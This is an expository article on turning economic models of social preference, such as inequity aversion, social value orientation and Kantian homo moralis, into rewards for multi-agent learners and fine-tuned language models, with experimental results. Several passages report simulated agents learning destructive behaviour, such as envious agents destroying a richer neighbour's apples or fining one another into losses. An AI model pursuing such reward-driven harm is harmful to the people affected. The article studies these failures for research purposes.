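# Using models of human social preferences as reward targets for AI agents

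## What social preference models are and how one becomes a reward

A social preference is a preference that depends on other people's outcomes or conduct as well as one's own outcome. Since the 1990s, behavioural economists have modelled these preferences as utility functions, which are formulas that assign a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person would choose. They wanted to explain why people in laboratory games give money to strangers or pay to take money away from them. Machine learning researchers have since used the same formulas as rewards, the quantities that artificial agents learn to increase.

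Suppose an agent divides ten dollars between itself and another party, and its reward is the number of dollars it keeps. Keeping everything scores 10 and an even split scores 5, so the agent will learn to keep everything. A fairness term can change this by subtracting 60 cents for every dollar by which the agent ends up ahead. Keeping everything then scores 10 − 6 = 4. Giving away two dollars leaves the agent six dollars ahead and scores 8 − 3.6 = 4.4. An even split still scores 5, so the agent now learns to split evenly under the same training procedure. If the deduction is only 30 cents, keeping everything scores 7, and the agent learns to keep everything, as it did without the fairness term. Researchers disagree about how to choose the size of the deduction and whether an agent's reward should include such a term at all.

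### Two games

The ten-dollar problem is the dictator game, a standard experiment in the field. One player, the dictator, splits a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Experimenters usually have anonymous strangers play once, so that players can't use generosity to gain a reputation or a later favour.

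If players care only about their own money, the dictator in a dictator game gives nothing. In an ultimatum game, the responder accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this offers one cent.

People play differently. In a survey of the evidence, *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, the economists Fehr and Schmidt (2006) report that dictators give 10 to 25 percent on average, with choices clustered at nothing and at half. Most ultimatum offers are between 40 and 50 percent, and responders reject offers below 20 percent 40 to 60 percent of the time. Raising the stakes changes little, and the pattern held in Indonesia with stakes worth three months of the subjects' income. Proposers offer more than dictators give, so fear of rejection must explain part of their generosity, but it cannot explain why dictators give anything.

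Any formula for this behaviour has to cover both a dictator who gives up money to raise a stranger's payoff and a responder who gives up money to lower one. Altruism alone, meaning a positive value on other people's money, would give the responder no reason to reject an offer, and spite alone would give the dictator no reason to share.

### The Fehr-Schmidt function

The best-known answer comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. They proposed that both kinds of behaviour spring from inequity aversion, a dislike of differences between one's own payoff and others', whether one is behind or ahead. For n players with payoffs x₁ to xₙ, the utility of player i is

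$$U_i(x) = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up the gaps to everyone who has more, divides the sum by n − 1 (the number of other players) and multiplies it by α, the envy weight. The third does the same for everyone who has less, using β, the guilt weight. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the effect of inequality from growing with the size of the group.

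Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below 1 and no larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, she would throw a dollar away just to reduce her lead, which they consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will give up a dollar if that costs the other player $1.25. They also leave out people with a negative β, who enjoy being ahead. They believe such people exist, but those people hardly affect the results of the games they study.

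The ultimatum game shows what the weights do. Call the responder's share s, with the whole pie equal to 1. Accepting a share below one half leaves the responder 1 − 2s behind, so acceptance is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejection leaves both with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts when

$$s \geq \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, the responder's threshold is 25 percent of the money. If the total is ten dollars, an offer of three is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 to her, so she accepts it. An offer of two is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she rejects it. The threshold rises to a third when α is 1 and to 44 percent when α is 4, but no value of α makes a responder reject an even split. A proposer with β above 0.5 offers an even split. One with β below 0.5 offers exactly the responder's threshold if he knows it, so an entirely selfish proposer who knows that the responder's α is 0.5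 offers a quarter of the money and looks mildly generous.

In the dictator game, the responder has no veto, so only β matters. Each dollar the dictator gives costs him one dollar and narrows his lead by two, which changes his utility by 2β − 1. He gives until the shares are equal if β exceeds 0.5, and gives nothing if β is lower. Real dictators often give more than nothing but less than half, as about 60 percent did in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the prediction is too extreme, and point out that a penalty that grows faster as the lead widens would fix it. Economists can accept the simplification, but it is more awkward for someone building an agent, because raising β from 0.49 to 0.51 turns an agent that gives nothing into one that gives half.

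Behaviour depends on the setting as well as the weights. In another experiment, nine proposers competed for a single responder, who could accept only the best offer. Within five or six rounds, the best offer had risen to almost the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their function leads to this outcome whatever the players' values of α and β. No single proposer can prevent the inequality, so each does better by trying to win. Selfish-looking behaviour in one environment is therefore weak evidence about the utility function that produced it, and a fairness term that works in one environment may have no effect in another.

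### Other ways to write the preference

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) proposed a similar model a year later in *ERC*, in which people care about their own payoff and their relative standing. In the Bolton-Ockenfels model, a player compares her share of the total with an equal share, 1/n, regardless of how the rest is divided among the others. Suppose three players end up with five dollars, nothing and ten dollars. The player with five has exactly a third, so she loses nothing from the inequality. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, she loses 2.5α for having less than one player and 2.5β for having more than the other. Fehr and Schmidt objected that a player who cares only about her relative share has no reason to aim a punishment at the right person. If one member of a group free-rides on everyone else's contributions, a contributor improves her relative position just as much by fining another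 contributor as by fining the free rider.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, dropped the dislike of gaps altogether. Their player puts some weight on her own payoff and the rest on a mixture of the group's total and the payoff of whoever has least:

$$U_i(x) = (1-\lambda)\,x_i + \lambda\left[\delta \min(x_1,\dots,x_n) + (1-\delta)\sum_j x_j\right]$$

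Here λ is her concern for the group and δ is the share of that concern that goes to the worst-off member. With both weights between 0 and 1, she never gains by making someone else poorer. One of Charness and Rabin's experiments distinguishes this model from Fehr and Schmidt's. Subjects chose between 400 units for each person and 375 for themselves with 750 for the other person. A Fehr-Schmidt player always takes the 400, since the alternative leaves her both poorer and behind. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023) reports that half of the subjects took the 375. The formula cannot predict a rejected ultimatum offer, so Charness and Rabin add reciprocity, which reduces the weight on another person's payoff once that person has misbehaved.

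Psychologists tend to use a simpler measure. Social value orientation is the weight someone gives to others' payoffs relative to their own, often written as an angle. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) describes a test in which a person makes six choices along sliding scales of money for self and other. The scorer averages each person's amounts across the six choices, subtracts 50 from both averages, and takes the arctangent of the other's result divided by the chooser's own. Averages of 80 for oneself and 70 for the other give arctan(20/30), or about 34 degrees, which is in the prosocial range of 22.45 to 57.15 degrees. Altruists score above that range, individualists between −12.04 and 22.45, and competitive people below −12.04. Each angle represents one fixed attitude towards the other person's payoff. Under inequity aversion, that attitude changes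 from positive to negative when one falls behind, and Fehr and Charness conclude that social value orientation cannot represent this.

Apart from the reciprocity term, everything so far depends only on payoffs. *Social Preferences*, a set of lecture notes by Dean (2017), shows what this leaves out with a thought experiment about an ultimatum game over ten dollars in which the proposer can offer at most two. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, a responder who rejects two dollars in the ordinary game must also reject it here, because the payoffs are identical. Most readers will feel that she might reasonably accept, since the proposer made the highest offer allowed.

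The economist Matthew Rabin built a model in 1993 that accounts for players' intentions. It measures the kindness of an act by comparing what the other player gets with the midpoint between the most and the least that player could have got, ignoring options that are worse for both. It then adds the product of the two players' kindness scores to each player's own payoff. The product is positive when both acts are kind or both are unkind, so players gain by returning kindness for kindness and unkindness for unkindness. Fehr and Schmidt describe a study that supports the idea, in which responders held out for more when a proposer had chosen the offer than when a random device had. But kindness in Rabin's model depends on what each player believes about the other's beliefs, and his version covers only two-player games. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their own function to keep it tractable.

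The two basic games sort these candidates by the behaviour each can generate.

| Model | A gift in the dictator game | A rejected low offer in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish utility | No | No |
| Altruism (fixed positive weight on the other's payoff) | Yes | No |
| Spite (fixed negative weight) | No | Yes |
| Fehr-Schmidt | Yes | Yes |
| Bolton-Ockenfels | Yes | Yes |
| Charness-Rabin, without reciprocity | Yes | No |
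| Rabin's reciprocity model | No, since the recipient has done nothing kind or unkind | Yes |

### From utility function to reward function

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more total reward over time. The rule that produces the number is the reward function. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, estimates the future reward that each action brings in each situation and updates the estimate after every trial. The procedure works the same way whatever the reward represents, so a designer can give the agent a social preference by computing a utility from everyone's payoffs and using it as the reward in place of the agent's own payoff. *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019) does this for a pair of Q-learning agents, subtracting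 from each agent's payoff a scaled difference between what the two received.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapts the Fehr-Schmidt model to groups of five agents that gather apples in a simulated landscape. Each agent gets one point per apple, minus the Fehr-Schmidt penalties. The agents need information about one another's rewards, and because they collect apples at different moments, the comparison has to use a smoothed record of recent rewards.

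Economists fit the formula to people's choices, while designers use it to produce an agent's choices. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their function does not explain why α and β are positive. A responder with a high α may dislike inequality as such, or she may want to punish an unfair intention, and in the ordinary ultimatum game both motives lead to the same rejection. A person keeps her actual motive when circumstances change, but an agent trained on the formula is rewarded only according to the formula, so it loses as much reward from a gap caused by luck as from an equal gap caused by theft.

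The formula is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. A social reward usually contains at least two proxies. Points or dollars stand in for how well each party fares, and the penalty terms stand in for fairness between them. Copying parameters from one paper to another can also cause mistakes, because notation varies. Fehr and Charness sometimes write α for the weight on the other person's payoff, so envy is a negative α, while *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) uses α for guilt.

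### Motive, description, standard

The same formula can be used in three ways in an AI system, and mixing them up causes much confusion. One use is as the agent's own motive. Player i is then the agent, and xᵢ is whatever the agent earns, as with the apple gatherers. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) treats both inequity aversion and social value orientation this way, each as a change to the reward of an agent in a social dilemma, where each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

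A social preference model can also describe the people an agent serves or deals with. Player i is then a person, and the formula helps predict what that person will choose. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* applies Fehr-Schmidt utilities to people in a ten-round trust game, where an investor sends money that grows before it reaches a trustee, who decides how much to return. Many trustees send back an even split in the final round, when they have nothing further to gain, and a guilt weight in the utility accounts for this. An agent could use such a model to predict people accurately without having a guilt term in its own reward.

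Finally, a social preference model can serve as a standard for judging outcomes for everyone. Philosophers and economists call such a standard a social welfare function, which is a rule that ranks outcomes for a whole group by how well each member fares. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats alignment, the problem of making AI systems respect human preferences, as a question of how to combine the conflicting preferences of many individuals. It tests its methods on people's preferences about matters such as kidney allocation and charitable food distribution. Developers may be choosing how to combine preferences without noticing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that when they train a model on feedback from many people, the training objective already contains a rule for turning disagreement into a single behaviour.

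A function that does well in one of these roles can fail in another. Suppose Ann has nothing while Ben and Carla share twenty dollars. Whether they get ten each or Ben gets two and Carla eighteen, Ann is ten behind on average, and her Fehr-Schmidt utility is −10α. This may describe Ann closely enough. Fehr and Schmidt call their inequity aversion "self-centered" and assume, for simplicity, that players do not mind inequality among the others, although Charness and Rabin found that their subjects did. But Ann's utility fails as a standard for all three people, because an agent that used it to divide the twenty dollars between Ben and Carla would have no reason to prefer ten and ten to two and eighteen.

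Adding up all three people's utilities would bring the gap between Ben and Carla back in, because the sum would count Ben's envy and Carla's guilt towards the common good. Whether envy should count is a moral question that we can't answer by fitting a model to laboratory data. The group's total payoff is a reasonable standard for judging outcomes, but Hughes and colleagues note that simply training agents on group reward works badly, because each agent is rewarded for work that others do and can learn to do nothing.

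Proposals for using social preferences in AI divide partly along these lines. Some researchers add a concern for others to each learning agent's reward and look for cooperation to follow. Others train language models on utility functions from economics, or try to recreate the drives from which human social feeling develops. Still others propose basing the target on a population's judgments about how an agent should act, removing malice and envy from people's preferences before counting them, or replacing preferences with norms. Some critics doubt that the formulas describe people well enough for any of this. Others see danger even in an accurate formula, because one that includes human envy can reward a strong optimiser for making somebody worse off.

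## Giving each learning agent a concern for others' payoffs

Agents that learn only from their own rewards often do badly together. If a group depends on a river that somebody has to clean, each agent earns more by leaving the work to the others, so nobody cleans it. The harm comes late and falls on everyone, so a learning agent struggles to connect it with its own earlier actions. Hughes and colleagues argue that a fairness term helps with both problems. It immediately reduces the gain from free-riding, because an agent that takes more than its share is ahead of the others long before the shared resource runs out.

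A written term is also easier to inspect than values that a system has inferred from examples. In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) recommend an approach between fixed rules and fully learned values, in which the designer states a moral principle, for instance as a reward, and the agent learns by experience how to act on it. They leave open whose principle it should be.

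### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested the fairness term in two games that later researchers have often reused. Both games put the five apple gatherers on a grid, where each agent sees only a 15-by-15 square of cells. An agent can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent and one point from the shooter.

In Cleanup, apples grow only if the water supply is clean enough. Waste builds up over time, and every episode starts with too much for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the orchard. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 percent chance of producing a new apple if at least three apples remain nearby, and a 0.5 percent chance if only one does. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone leaves some apples unpicked.

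To compare agents that eat at different moments, Hughes and colleagues keep a running score for every agent j:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here r is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor (which makes later rewards count for less), and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. Each agent then learns from r minus the two Fehr-Schmidt penalties, computed from running scores instead of final payoffs.

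Every agent observes everyone's running score at every step. In a search over the weights, an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05 gave the strongest results. This envy weight is higher than economists usually estimate for people.

The guilt weight is tiny, but the running score makes both penalties much stronger than the weights alone would. Suppose γλ is 0.97. An apple worth one point still counts for about half a point after 23 steps, and its contributions over all later steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33. An agent that stays ahead of everyone loses 0.05 × 33, or about 1.7 points, to guilt for each apple it eats. An agent that stays behind loses 5/4 × 33, or about 42 points, to envy for each apple that one of its four rivals eats.

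### Why each penalty suits one game

In Cleanup, when groups of five agents had the guilt term, two of them consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples than selfish agents did. An agent that is ahead can shrink its lead by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for others to eat, and agents learn this quickly by trial and error. The envy term did not help, because an agent that is behind can fine its rivals, but the fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

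The result was reversed in Harvest, where guilt brought only a small improvement and envy a much larger one, even when only one agent in five had the envy term. Guilt helped little because who is ahead depends on which apples happen to be nearby, and this changes too fast to teach restraint. The envious agent fined the others when they picked too many apples. It loses one point each time it fines a rival, but soon recovers it if the fine wipes out the rival's lead, and the rival learns to avoid what it was fined for. The group lost a great deal to fines along the way. The envy term can also reward pure destruction. In a side experiment, agents with this term pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, even though pressing it gained them nothing.

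Hughes and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the penalties mattered. When they delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup or the envy signal in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. This supports their claim that the penalties work as an early warning and counts against the simpler explanation that any extra penalty would have helped.

Guilt puts little pressure on free-riders when few agents cooperate. Suppose that free-riders earn d in the short run, cooperators earn a smaller amount c, and x of the N agents cooperate. A free-rider then earns (d − c)x/N more than the group average. If nobody cooperates, this lead is zero, so there is no guilt penalty and no pressure to change. The penalty grows only as more agents cooperate. In the experiments, too, guilt produced cooperation only when a large part of the group had the guilt term in their rewards. Unlike an envious agent, which can police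 a group alone, a lone guilty agent mostly works for the benefit of the others, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

### Rewarding others' gains

The other main approach rewards an agent directly when others do well. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent a weighted average of its own reward and its partner's:

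$$U_i = (1-\alpha)\,R_i + \alpha R_j$$

This α is a weight on the partner's reward, not a measure of envy. They studied the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Hunting yields a high reward only if both players hunt, while foraging is safe. Suppose that each player gets 2 if both hunt, a player who forages always gets 1, and a player who hunts alone loses 2. A selfish player should hunt only if she thinks her partner is at least 75 percent likely to hunt. If she values her partner's payoff as much as her own (α = 0.5), the threshold falls to 37.5 percent, because she also counts the harm to a partner who hunts alone.

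Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that raising either player's α makes a pair of learners more likely to settle on hunting, and that one sufficiently prosocial player can be enough. That player also benefits, because joint hunting is the best outcome for both. The effect was weaker in larger games. When five players' success depended on whoever made the least effort, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. The proof also depends on the players agreeing about which outcome is best. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma.

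Unlike inequity aversion, a prosocial reward gives an agent no credit for making someone else poorer, so the agent has no reason to fine others out of envy. But it also ignores how the total is divided, so with α = 0.5, ten apples for one agent and none for the other score the same as five each.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation to make the division itself a target. They measure the angle θ between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others, and penalise the agent for missing its target angle:

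$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}} - \theta\rvert$$

An agent that earns 10 while the others average 5 has an angle of about 27 degrees. If its target is 45 degrees, an equal division, it can reach it by earning less or by helping the others earn more. The angle depends only on the ratio between the agent's payoff and the others' average, so one apple each meets the target as well as a hundred each.

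McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In Cleanup, populations where every agent had a 45-degree target earned a total of about 1 point per episode, hardly better than the −10 earned by selfish agents. They did not get the river cleaned, even though people with an angle of 45 degrees count as prosocial on the psychologists' scale. Populations with a 90-degree target, meaning that all reward should go to others, earned 564 but divided it unequally, scoring 0.41 on an equality scale where 1 means that everyone gets the same. Most of these agents satisfied their target by working for others, while a few specialised in eating the apples.

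Mixed populations avoided much of this. When individual targets varied around an average of 75 degrees, total earnings in Cleanup rose to 1,939 and equality to 0.87. In HarvestPatch, the uniform altruists earned more in total than the mixed populations (1,553 against 1,168), but their equality score was much lower (0.29 against 0.76). Agents with higher targets did more cleaning and left the last apple in a patch more often. The outcome therefore depended on the mix of motives in the whole group, and a developer who supplies only one of the agents cannot choose that mix.

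### Combining altruism and fairness

Altruism and fairness fail in different ways, so a natural next step is to combine them. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, do this with a single formula. The paper went online only in July 2026, but it carries a 2022 conference date and compares its method with others from that time. For two agents with positive rewards, the utility is

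$$u = \left(\alpha\, r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and lowering ρ below 1 strengthens the preference for an even division. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 1, a split of ten and zero has a utility of 5, the same as five each. At ρ = 0.5, the utility of ten and zero falls to 2.5, while that of five each stays at 5. The utility never rises when someone gets less, so the agent can favour equality without gaining from another agent's loss.

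Hughes and colleagues compare what agents have earned so far. Wei and colleagues instead apply the formula to the total discounted reward that follows each action, so an agent that cleans now can get credit for apples that grow later.

Wei and colleagues ran ten trials in a version of Cleanup with two agents, where each attempt to clean failed half the time. With the new method (α = 0.3, ρ = 0.2), both agents learned to clean in nine of the ten trials. Both learned to clean in two trials under inequity aversion, and in none when the agents were selfish or shared a group reward. Agents using the new method collected about 310 points per thousand steps, compared with 140 for inequity aversion, 180 for group reward and 120 for selfish agents. Their equality score was 0.77, compared with 0.60 for inequity aversion.

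When cleaning always worked, the gap narrowed: both agents cleaned in six trials with the method and in three with inequity aversion. The method also scored highest in Harvest, with 720 points per thousand steps, compared with 430 for inequity aversion and 490 for selfish agents, but this comparison used a single random seed. A concern for fairness could change little there, since even the selfish pair divided the apples almost equally. The tests used only two agents, so they don't show whether the method would solve the harder problem of sharing work among five.

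### A rerun of the older methods

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) compared the older rewards under the same conditions. They chose the weights using three training runs and measured the results on eight new ones. Their version of social value orientation adds an agent's own and others' rewards in fixed proportions instead of setting a target angle. The table gives the average total for the group and the average for its poorest member, with five agents in Cleanup and seven in Commons Harvest, a game related to Harvest.

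| Reward | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Commons Harvest, total | Commons Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Prosocial | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Social value orientation | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Inequity aversion | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |

All three social rewards greatly increased production in Cleanup, which confirms the central claim of the earlier work. The prosocial group produced the most, but its two poorest agents did 96 percent of the cleaning, and one of them ended with nothing. The inequity-averse group produced less, but its poorest agent was better off.

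Mohamed and colleagues think that inequity aversion reduced production because it is based on past rewards. An agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner's apples are about to grow. With a strong guilt penalty, agents stopped eating. When Mohamed and colleagues added a forecast of each agent's future rewards, and had agents estimate one another's rewards instead of observing them, the total rose to 1,353 and the poorest agent's share to 252. All five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning. The forecast helped only when agents could see the whole map, and it misled them when their view was limited.

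The Commons Harvest result is harder to reconcile with the success of envy in 2018. Agents with inequity aversion fired at one another, and only fines can push a total so far below zero. The average is very uncertain (±4,576 points). The set-up also differed from the original in its map, learning algorithm and number of agents, and all seven agents had the same weights, whereas one envious agent had been enough in Harvest. Still, the result shows that punishment can become mutually destructive when every agent has a reason to punish.

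In a control experiment in the same game, Mohamed and colleagues rescaled each agent's own reward and gave the agent no information about the others. The poorest agent then earned 31 points, more than under any of the social rewards. This is another reason for caution, because a better result for the worst-off agent can come from a change in how learning proceeds, without any concern for others.

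New work still builds on these older rewards. *Fairness over Equality*, for example, keeps the running scores and adapts the comparison to agents with unequal roles.

### Social value orientation in traffic

Outside games, researchers have used social value orientation mainly for driving, where a car must often either go first or give way. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites several such uses, including Le and Malikopoulos's 2022 control method for connected and automated vehicles. Other systems use the angle to describe drivers. For example, *SocialTraj* (2025) assigns each vehicle an angle to predict where it will go.

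Driving also lacks the clear scores that agents have in a game. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), which uses a social reward to generate simulated traffic, points out that a driver usually can't observe another driver's goal, so concern for others can extend only to what the driver can infer, such as their safety and comfort. It also argues that a single angle can't distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who gives little weight to anyone's safety, including his own.

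*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) adds a related term to the reward of each simulated automated car, a penalty for the delay that its choice of route causes others. In a model of a real road network with ten such cars, six reached their destinations faster than with a selfish reward, and the average travel time across the whole system fell.

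In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested social value orientation with real people. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, each using a keyboard to adjust their speed at a crossing. Each started with 50 points and lost some for changing speed. The first to cross gained 50, while a collision left the vehicle's player with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

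Yang and colleagues studied 3,456 encounters between human players and found that the two players' angles added up to about 90 degrees when they crossed smoothly. Two selfish players raced each other, and two altruistic players both held back. A smooth crossing needed one player to claim priority and the other to yield, so raising every player's concern for others would not have helped.

They put this finding into a language model's instructions, along with two other norms: making the outcome predictable early and respecting whoever has the advantage. They then trained a smaller, faster model to copy its decisions and had it play with people. The agent and its human partner had a joint score 43 percent higher than that of human pairs and almost four times that of the same system without the norms. The human partners also scored higher with this agent than with any of the others tested. The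 three norms also worked as reward terms in reinforcement learning. Because the live test used all three together, it doesn't show how much social value orientation contributed on its own.

### Matching people and serving them

Designers usually set the weights in these rewards to whichever values give the best results in the game. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) took theirs from human data instead. Forty people had chosen between safe payments and lotteries, sometimes on behalf of a partner, and had rated their happiness during the task. Mehta and Shah estimated how much worse people felt about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves. They used the estimate, 1.118, as a guilt weight for two simulated agents playing a similar game. The agents chose the safe option 45.9 percent of the time, close to the human figure of 48.4 percent.

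This match is weak evidence that the weight captures human guilt. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt. Each condition also had only one training run. The units differ too, since the estimate is in points on a happiness scale, while the agents' penalty multiplies a shortfall in payoffs.

Matching people's choices is clearly a different goal from making people better off, so even a perfect match would not show that the agents benefited anyone. The agents with the human-derived weight had the lowest total return of the four groups Mehta and Shah compared, 18.4 against 22.7 for selfish agents. Those totals seem to include the guilt penalties, so the loss in actual winnings was probably smaller.

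The experiments give good evidence that a social reward can make simulated agents cooperate, at least when its form suits the game. They give far less evidence that people benefit, because nearly all of them measure success by simulated agents' apples, points or travel times. Yang and colleagues measured how people fared with such an agent, but only in a keyboard game with rounds of about six seconds.

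## Training language models on utility functions from economics

The simulated apple gatherers started with no learned behavior, so the reward shaped everything they did. A language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and its developer has usually trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. Those ratings help make the model a good assistant for one user, but they offer much less guidance on how it should set a price or bargain, where the result depends on what someone else does.

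Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that developers should choose a language model agent's preferences before releasing it into a market, and write them down as a utility function. Developers can use the function to make predictions about situations that nobody has rated yet. It is also easy to inspect, like the written reward terms for simulated agents.

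Without this step, behaviour varies greatly between models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated in nearly every game that Lu and colleagues gave it, almost regardless of the payoffs. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that language models often fail to act morally in social dilemmas when doing so would lower their payoff, even if the instructions make the moral issue explicit.

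Simple instructions did not solve the problem either. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested, it still repaid a cooperative partner every time, although cheating would have earned it more.

### A selfish agent and a Kantian one

Lu and colleagues made two new versions of GPT-4o. One was supposed to maximise its own payoff. The other was supposed to follow *homo moralis*, a model that the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull published in 2013. A *homo moralis* player cares about her own payoff, but also asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. If π(x, y) is her own expected payoff when she uses strategy x and the other player uses strategy y, her utility is

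$$u(x, \hat{y}) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, \hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

Here ŷ is the strategy she expects from the other player, and κ is the weight on the Kantian question. A selfish player has κ = 0. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5 for the moral agent.

Both terms contain only her own payoff, so she gives no weight to what the other player earns and, unlike a Fehr-Schmidt player, does not mind being ahead or behind. *Homo moralis* preferences are social only in that they depend on how the other player might act, including in an imagined case where he copies her.

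All the training examples came from one game, the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees this choice before making her own. In one example, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. Each player is equally likely to move first and has to choose in advance what to do in every situation. Lu and colleagues took the agents' beliefs from an earlier experiment with 112 people: 33 percent of opponents cooperate when they move first, 28 percent return cooperation, and 11 percent cooperate after a defection.

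Against these opponents, a selfish player should cooperate when she moves first, which earns about 47 points compared with 44 for defecting, and always defect when she moves second. This strategy averages 51.2 points over both roles, compared with 49.7 if she returns cooperation. But if both players follow the selfish strategy, the second mover exploits the first and they average 62 points, compared with 81 if both return cooperation. With equal weight on the two terms, a *homo moralis* player values the selfish strategy at 56.6 and returning cooperation at 65.3, so she returns cooperation.

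Lu and colleagues solved 400 such problems for each agent, each with different payoffs, and wrote out the calculation and the answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on these solutions, adjusting its parameters so that it would produce similar ones. For 80 percent of the examples, they picked games in which the right answer differed from the one an altruistic or inequity-averse player would give.

The utility function therefore plays a less direct role here than it did for the apple gatherers. It generates answers for the model to imitate but never scores what the model does. The model could match those answers by learning a simpler rule that happens to fit them, and only tests on other problems can show whether it has.

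### Results in three games

Lu and colleagues tested the agents on six versions of each of three games. In their trust game, the first player can settle for 30 points each or invest, which lets the second player share a larger sum evenly or keep most of it. In their ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between 50 points each and a fixed uneven split, and a rejection leaves both players with 10. The table shows how often each group made the more cooperative choice.

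| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Kantian agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: shares the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an even split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an uneven split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

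Training made the two agents behave clearly differently in the prisoner's dilemma, the game they had trained on. The selfish agent exploited every cooperative partner. The Kantian agent returned cooperation every time in five of the six versions, but only 32 percent of the time in the sixth.

The formula explains that exception. In the sixth version, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while exploitation gave one player 90 and the other 10. Players who are equally likely to have either role average 50 from exploitation, so a rule that lets one exploit the other passes the Kantian test. *Homo moralis* can therefore favour a very unequal outcome that a strong guilt weight would rule out.

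The agents followed their utility functions less closely in the other two games. In the trust game, a selfish player should never share the proceeds, but the selfish agent shared them more than half the time. In the ultimatum game, both agents should accept every uneven split, since neither utility function includes envy and accepting even the worst split earns 15 points, while rejecting it earns 10. The selfish agent rejected the worst split every time and the Kantian agent rejected it 98 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for people and 46 percent for GPT-4o before the training.

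The agents' behavior also depended on how their instructions were worded. When Lu and colleagues left out the cues about the agent's identity, the selfish agent shared the proceeds of the trust game 9 percent of the time, down from 55 percent, and the Kantian agent accepted the worst ultimatum offer 78 percent of the time, up from 2 percent. Changes of this size would matter to anyone relying on the agent, though Lu and colleagues describe the effect of these cues as limited.

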